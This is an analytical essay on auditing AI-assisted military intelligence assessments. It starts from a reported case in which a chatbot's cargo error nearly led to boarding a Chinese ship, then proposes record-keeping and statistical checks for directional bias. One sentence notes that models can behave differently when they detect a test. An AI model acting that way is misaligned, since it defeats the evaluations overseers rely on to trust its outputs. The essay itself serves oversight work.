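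According to Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and got the cargo wrong. The analyst had AI write up this conclusion in the usual format of an intelligence report. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and called the operation off. One of CNN's four sources called the report "entirely false" and said it had "almost started a war". CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying.

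Three senior Democratic senators then asked for inspectors general to have unrestricted access to examine the episode, according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026). They also wanted an investigation of reports that an AI targeting platform had relied on outdated geographical data in a strike on Minab, Iran. The public accounts of the ship depend on anonymous sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions about it.

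Even if every detail of the case is right, it does not establish that the chatbot is biased towards threat. Almost no cargo ships carry parts for nuclear weapons, so even if a chatbot's serious mistakes about cargoes were random, nearly all of them would make the ship look more dangerous than it is.

False alarms are also easier to discover. This one sent aircraft into the air, which gave officials a strong reason to recheck the evidence. If the chatbot had wrongly cleared a ship that really was carrying weapons parts, the ship would have sailed on and probably nobody would have looked again. (A missed invasion is different, because the invasion itself exposes the error. The kind of error that goes unnoticed therefore depends on the subject.)

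To estimate the lean, officials would have to check a random sample of the ships the chatbot cleared. Suppose it reviews 2,000 manifests, flags 20 ships and clears 1,980. Officials investigate all 20 and find 15 false alarms. They then check 200 of the cleared ships and find one carrying weapons parts, which suggests about 10 missed ships in all. With 15 false alarms and 10 misses, the chatbot appears to lean slightly towards threat. But finding one case in 200 is consistent with anything from 1 missed ship to about 55, so the chatbot could easily lean the other way. Without the sample, officials would know of 15 false alarms and no misses, and would probably conclude that the chatbot overstated threats.

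CNN's sources said that comparable errors had happened before, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. More such cases would show that the checks are weak, but if people discovered them all in the same way, they still would not reveal the directional bias.

### What the American analytic standard requires

American intelligence agencies already have a written standard for analysis, Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203). The current text dates mainly from 2015. It requires analysis to be objective, independent of political considerations, timely and based on all available sources. On objectivity, it directs analysts to be aware of their assumptions, use methods that reveal and reduce bias, and consider contrary information. It also lists nine tradecraft standards, such as describing the quality of sources, separating evidence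 from assumptions, considering alternatives, and explaining any change from earlier judgments.

Analysts express uncertainty with a fixed set of words, each assigned a range of probabilities. "Unlikely" means 20 to 45%, "likely" means 55 to 80% and "very likely" means 80 to 95%. They also explain how confident they are in the basis for a judgment, but they must not put that confidence level in the same sentence as the likelihood.

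The ship report may well have broken these rules, since readers told that a ship carries weapons parts should also be told if a chatbot inferred it. But a report can follow every rule and still come from an assessor with a directional bias. Suppose the correct probability of attack in a series of crises is 22%, and an analyst believes it is 44%. The analyst describes the sources honestly, considers alternatives and writes "unlikely" every time, as an unbiased analyst would, so the 22-point bias does not appear in the text.

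Reviewers apply the standards in ICD 203 to one report at a time, but directional bias shows up only across many reports. If an agency says that an attack is "likely" and none comes, the judgment may have been sound. If it says so 50 times and 15 attacks come, it is overstating the threat, though each of the 50 reports might pass review. ICD 203 includes accuracy among its nine standards, but it acknowledges that accuracy can be hard to establish and that reviewers can evaluate it only afterwards, if someone has collected the necessary information.

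A project at Air University, the US Air Force's centre for professional military education, is testing language models against ICD 203. The testing is worthwhile because a model that confuses evidence with assumption is unfit to draft assessments. But language models imitate a required form very well. A developer could train one to describe its sources, add an alternative explanation and choose words from the approved scale without making its probabilities any more accurate. A high score should therefore not count as evidence that a model is free of directional bias.

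### Calls for records, and gaps in oversight

A June 2026 article in the CIA's journal argues that existing rules do not show agencies how to validate a machine-generated judgment or trace AI's influence on a report. It recommends that analysts mark which parts AI contributed and describe the requests they made to it. It also calls for audit logs, validation steps and after-action reviews of cases in which AI led to mistakes or inaccurate threat assessments.

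The logs would be a large improvement. If an agency reviews assessments only after known mistakes, its reviews would share the main weakness of official inquiries, so it should also review some assessments at random. The article also suggests using several AI models to avoid converging on one answer, but this helps less than it seems to because models from different companies often make the same errors.

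Existing oversight may be too weak to ensure that such records are kept. In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the Pentagon's rules for responsible AI. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, officials said the department had reported 378 uses of AI as of February. GAO surveyed ten parts of the department, including the Defense Intelligence Agency, about one use each. Seven said someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and three did not know, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*. Four said their offices had not identified the operational risks.

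GAO cautions that ten cases cannot represent the whole department, and the survey dates from the summer of 2025. It also covered systems such as automatic target recognition, which are quite different from a chatbot that drafts assessments. Even staff who monitor a system could check it for crashes and invented facts for years without calculating whether its estimates tend to be too high or too low.

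The department's central office for responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. Its coordinating council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and still had no charter when GAO reported. Kane and Chaudhry find that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 similarly calls for AI that is reliable and controllable, but neither assigns that task to an office nor directs any money to it.

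GAO notes that the January strategy also makes objectivity a primary criterion for buying a model. Mean signed error on past assessments would be one sensible measure of it. A buyer who has kept no drafts or records of outcomes can't calculate that error and would have to rely on the supplier's assurances.

### Seven records to keep

An agency could make its AI-assisted assessments auditable by keeping seven things for each one.

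| Record | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| Model version | Score each model separately |
| Full request, including standing instructions | Check whether the officer suggested an answer |
| Sources supplied or retrieved | Rerun the file and trace each claim to its origin |
| First draft | See the model's judgment before anyone changed it |
| Human edits, with times and reasons | Measure what the analyst added |
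| Numerical probability | Score the judgment |
| Date for review | Check quiet cases as well as known failures |

The record should state what event the probability refers to, the date by which the event would occur, and whether the probability is a best estimate or a worst case. If a judgment will take years to resolve, the agency can add anchor questions that resolve sooner.

The model version matters more than it used to because the Pentagon now changes models quickly. Its strategy requires it to adopt leading new models within 30 days of release. In May 2026, after a dispute with Anthropic over limits on the use of Claude, the department increased the number of suppliers cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight, according to Kane and Chaudhry. DefenseScoop later reported that the department was poised to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic by October. If an office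 collects 240 resolved forecasts in a year but uses three models for four months each, it has 80 forecasts per model. For an accurate forecaster, that is enough to reliably detect a lean of about 8 points but not one of 5.

Saved files partly solve this problem, because the office can run them through both the old model and the new one before switching. It should choose files whose outcomes are still unknown, so that the outcomes can't be in either model's training data.

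The list of sources would also help investigators establish who or what caused an error. The Decoder reports that the American military used AI to pick thousands of targets but missed a note saying that one was a school. If the note was in the file the system received, the system or its users overlooked it, but if it was in another database, the failure happened before any model was involved.

Records of normal work have an advantage over every test described so far. Models can behave differently when they detect a test, but these records show officers using them for actual work.

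### Separating the model's lean from the analyst's

The error in a finished assessment is the error in the model's draft plus the change made by the analyst. If d is the draft probability, f the final one and o the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if not), then:

f − o = (d − o) + (f − d)

Averaging each part over many assessments shows where a directional bias came from. Suppose two offices each have 300 resolved forecasts on unrelated questions, with every question worded so that a higher number means more threat.

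| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Average in the model's draft | 38% | 24% |
| Average in the final report | 30% | 30% |
| Share of events that happened | 22% | 22% |
| Lean of the draft | +16 | +2 |
| Change made by analysts | −8 | +6 |
| Lean of the final report | +8 | +8 |

Office A's analysts are correcting half of a large lean in the drafts, while Office B's analysts are adding most of their office's lean to drafts that are about right (a 2-point lean in 300 forecasts could be luck). Replacing the model might help Office A but would do almost nothing for Office B. An auditor who saw only the final reports would find the same lean in both offices and might recommend the same remedy.

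An agency can measure the analysts' part of the calculation within weeks because it does not depend on outcomes. The measurement needs about as few cases as a comparison of two models, but it also requires a record of who made each change, which the investigators at Central Command usually lacked.

The analyst's request also shapes the draft. The auditor can measure this effect by rerunning Office A's files with neutral requests. If the average draft falls from 38% to 26%, then 12 of the 16 points came from the way the analysts asked, and only 4 from the model and its sources. In that case, a new model might not help Office A either.

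An analyst who makes only small edits to a model's draft may not have independently agreed with it. People who see a number first tend to stay close to it, and a busy analyst may just accept the draft. For a random sample of assessments, the agency could ask analysts to record their own probability before they see the model's. The log should also include drafts that analysts abandoned. Otherwise, if an analyst asks a chatbot five times and keeps the most alarming answer, an auditor would see only that the analyst accepted an alarming answer, and could wrongly attribute the alarmism to the model.

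### One error that looks like several confirmations

Once an AI-written report enters an agency's database, other analysts and their chatbots can find it and cite it. If the first report on the ship had stayed in circulation, a second analyst's chatbot could have retrieved it and used it in a summary of Chinese shipments to the region, and a third could have used both in a paper on Iran's nuclear programme. A commander would then have seen three reports in agreement, all based on one chatbot's mistake.

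Counting the same evidence more than once can greatly inflate a probability. Suppose analysts start with a 1% chance that a ship is carrying weapons parts. They receive a report that is ten times as likely to appear if the ship is carrying them as if it isn't, which raises the probability to about 9%. Two more independent reports of the same strength would raise it to about 91%. But if chatbots wrote the second and third reports from the first, those reports add no evidence and the probability should stay at about 9%.

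Intelligence agencies had this problem long before AI, as the single informant behind the reports on Iraq's mobile laboratories shows. Language models make it worse because they produce text quickly and rephrase their sources, which makes copies hard to recognize. Format can also hide the problem. Schuler writes that the ship report's familiar layout apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product.

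Recycling chatbot output can also turn random errors into a directional bias. Analysts write reports about ships they suspect, but rarely about ships that seem harmless. Even if a chatbot makes as many reassuring errors as alarming ones, the alarming ones are more likely to enter the database, where later chatbots will use them as evidence.

A record of sources can prevent this. If every claim has a label identifying the original intercept, photograph or informant, software can count the origins of a claim instead of the reports that repeat it. A claim whose only origin is a chatbot's inference would have a count of zero. When officials discover an error, they can use the same labels to find and correct every later report that relied on it.

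### Objections to keeping these records

A complete log would be more sensitive than most of the reports in it, because it would show a foreign spy what an agency was asking about and what it did not know. Some officials will object to the logs for this reason. An agency can protect the log by keeping it on the same secret network as the reports, limiting who can search it and letting cleared inspectors do the audit. It could then publish only the number of forecasts and the average error. The Canadian study of 1,514 intelligence forecasts shows that researchers can publish detailed accuracy scores without exposing the intelligence behind them.

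Secrecy would still make outside checks difficult. GAO has noted that the Defense Department is exempt from the inventory of AI uses that other federal agencies submit. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post on the GAO findings, relays a Marine Corps complaint that tools for responsible AI were not available on classified systems, and an Air Force complaint that suppliers revealed too little about their models. To address the Air Force complaint, an agency could write contracts that require suppliers to give notice of every change to a model and access to old versions for an agreed period.

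Workload is a weaker objection. Software can save the version, request, sources, drafts and edits automatically, so the analyst only has to enter a probability and a review date. The Canadian analysts recorded probabilities for almost seven years. Establishing what happened takes longer, but an agency can check a random sample. Checking 250 assessments a year at 20 minutes each would take one person about 83 hours, or roughly two weeks. Hard cases will take longer, and during a war even two weeks may be difficult to spare. The agency may then have to postpone the reviews, but it must still save the records at the time because nobody will be able to reconstruct them later.

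The most serious objection is that analysts who know they will be scored may write defensively. They could move every estimate towards 50%, replace clear forecasts with words such as "could", or discuss their real views by telephone. Scoring rules discourage moving estimates towards 50%. An analyst who believes an attack has a 90% chance can expect a Brier score of 0.09 for reporting 90% and 0.18, which is twice as bad, for reporting 60%. But this works only if analysts care about their average score. Someone who expects punishment for one famous miss and no reward for a hundred good forecasts will still hedge.

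An agency can reduce that fear by scoring offices instead of individuals and by keeping the results out of promotion and disciplinary decisions. It can also require a probability for every main judgment, so that analysts can't use "could" to avoid committing to an estimate. These steps won't reassure analysts who don't trust their leaders, and some will keep their real views out of the log. The log will then contain less of what analysts think, but it will still contain the model's first drafts, which are enough to measure the model's directional bias.
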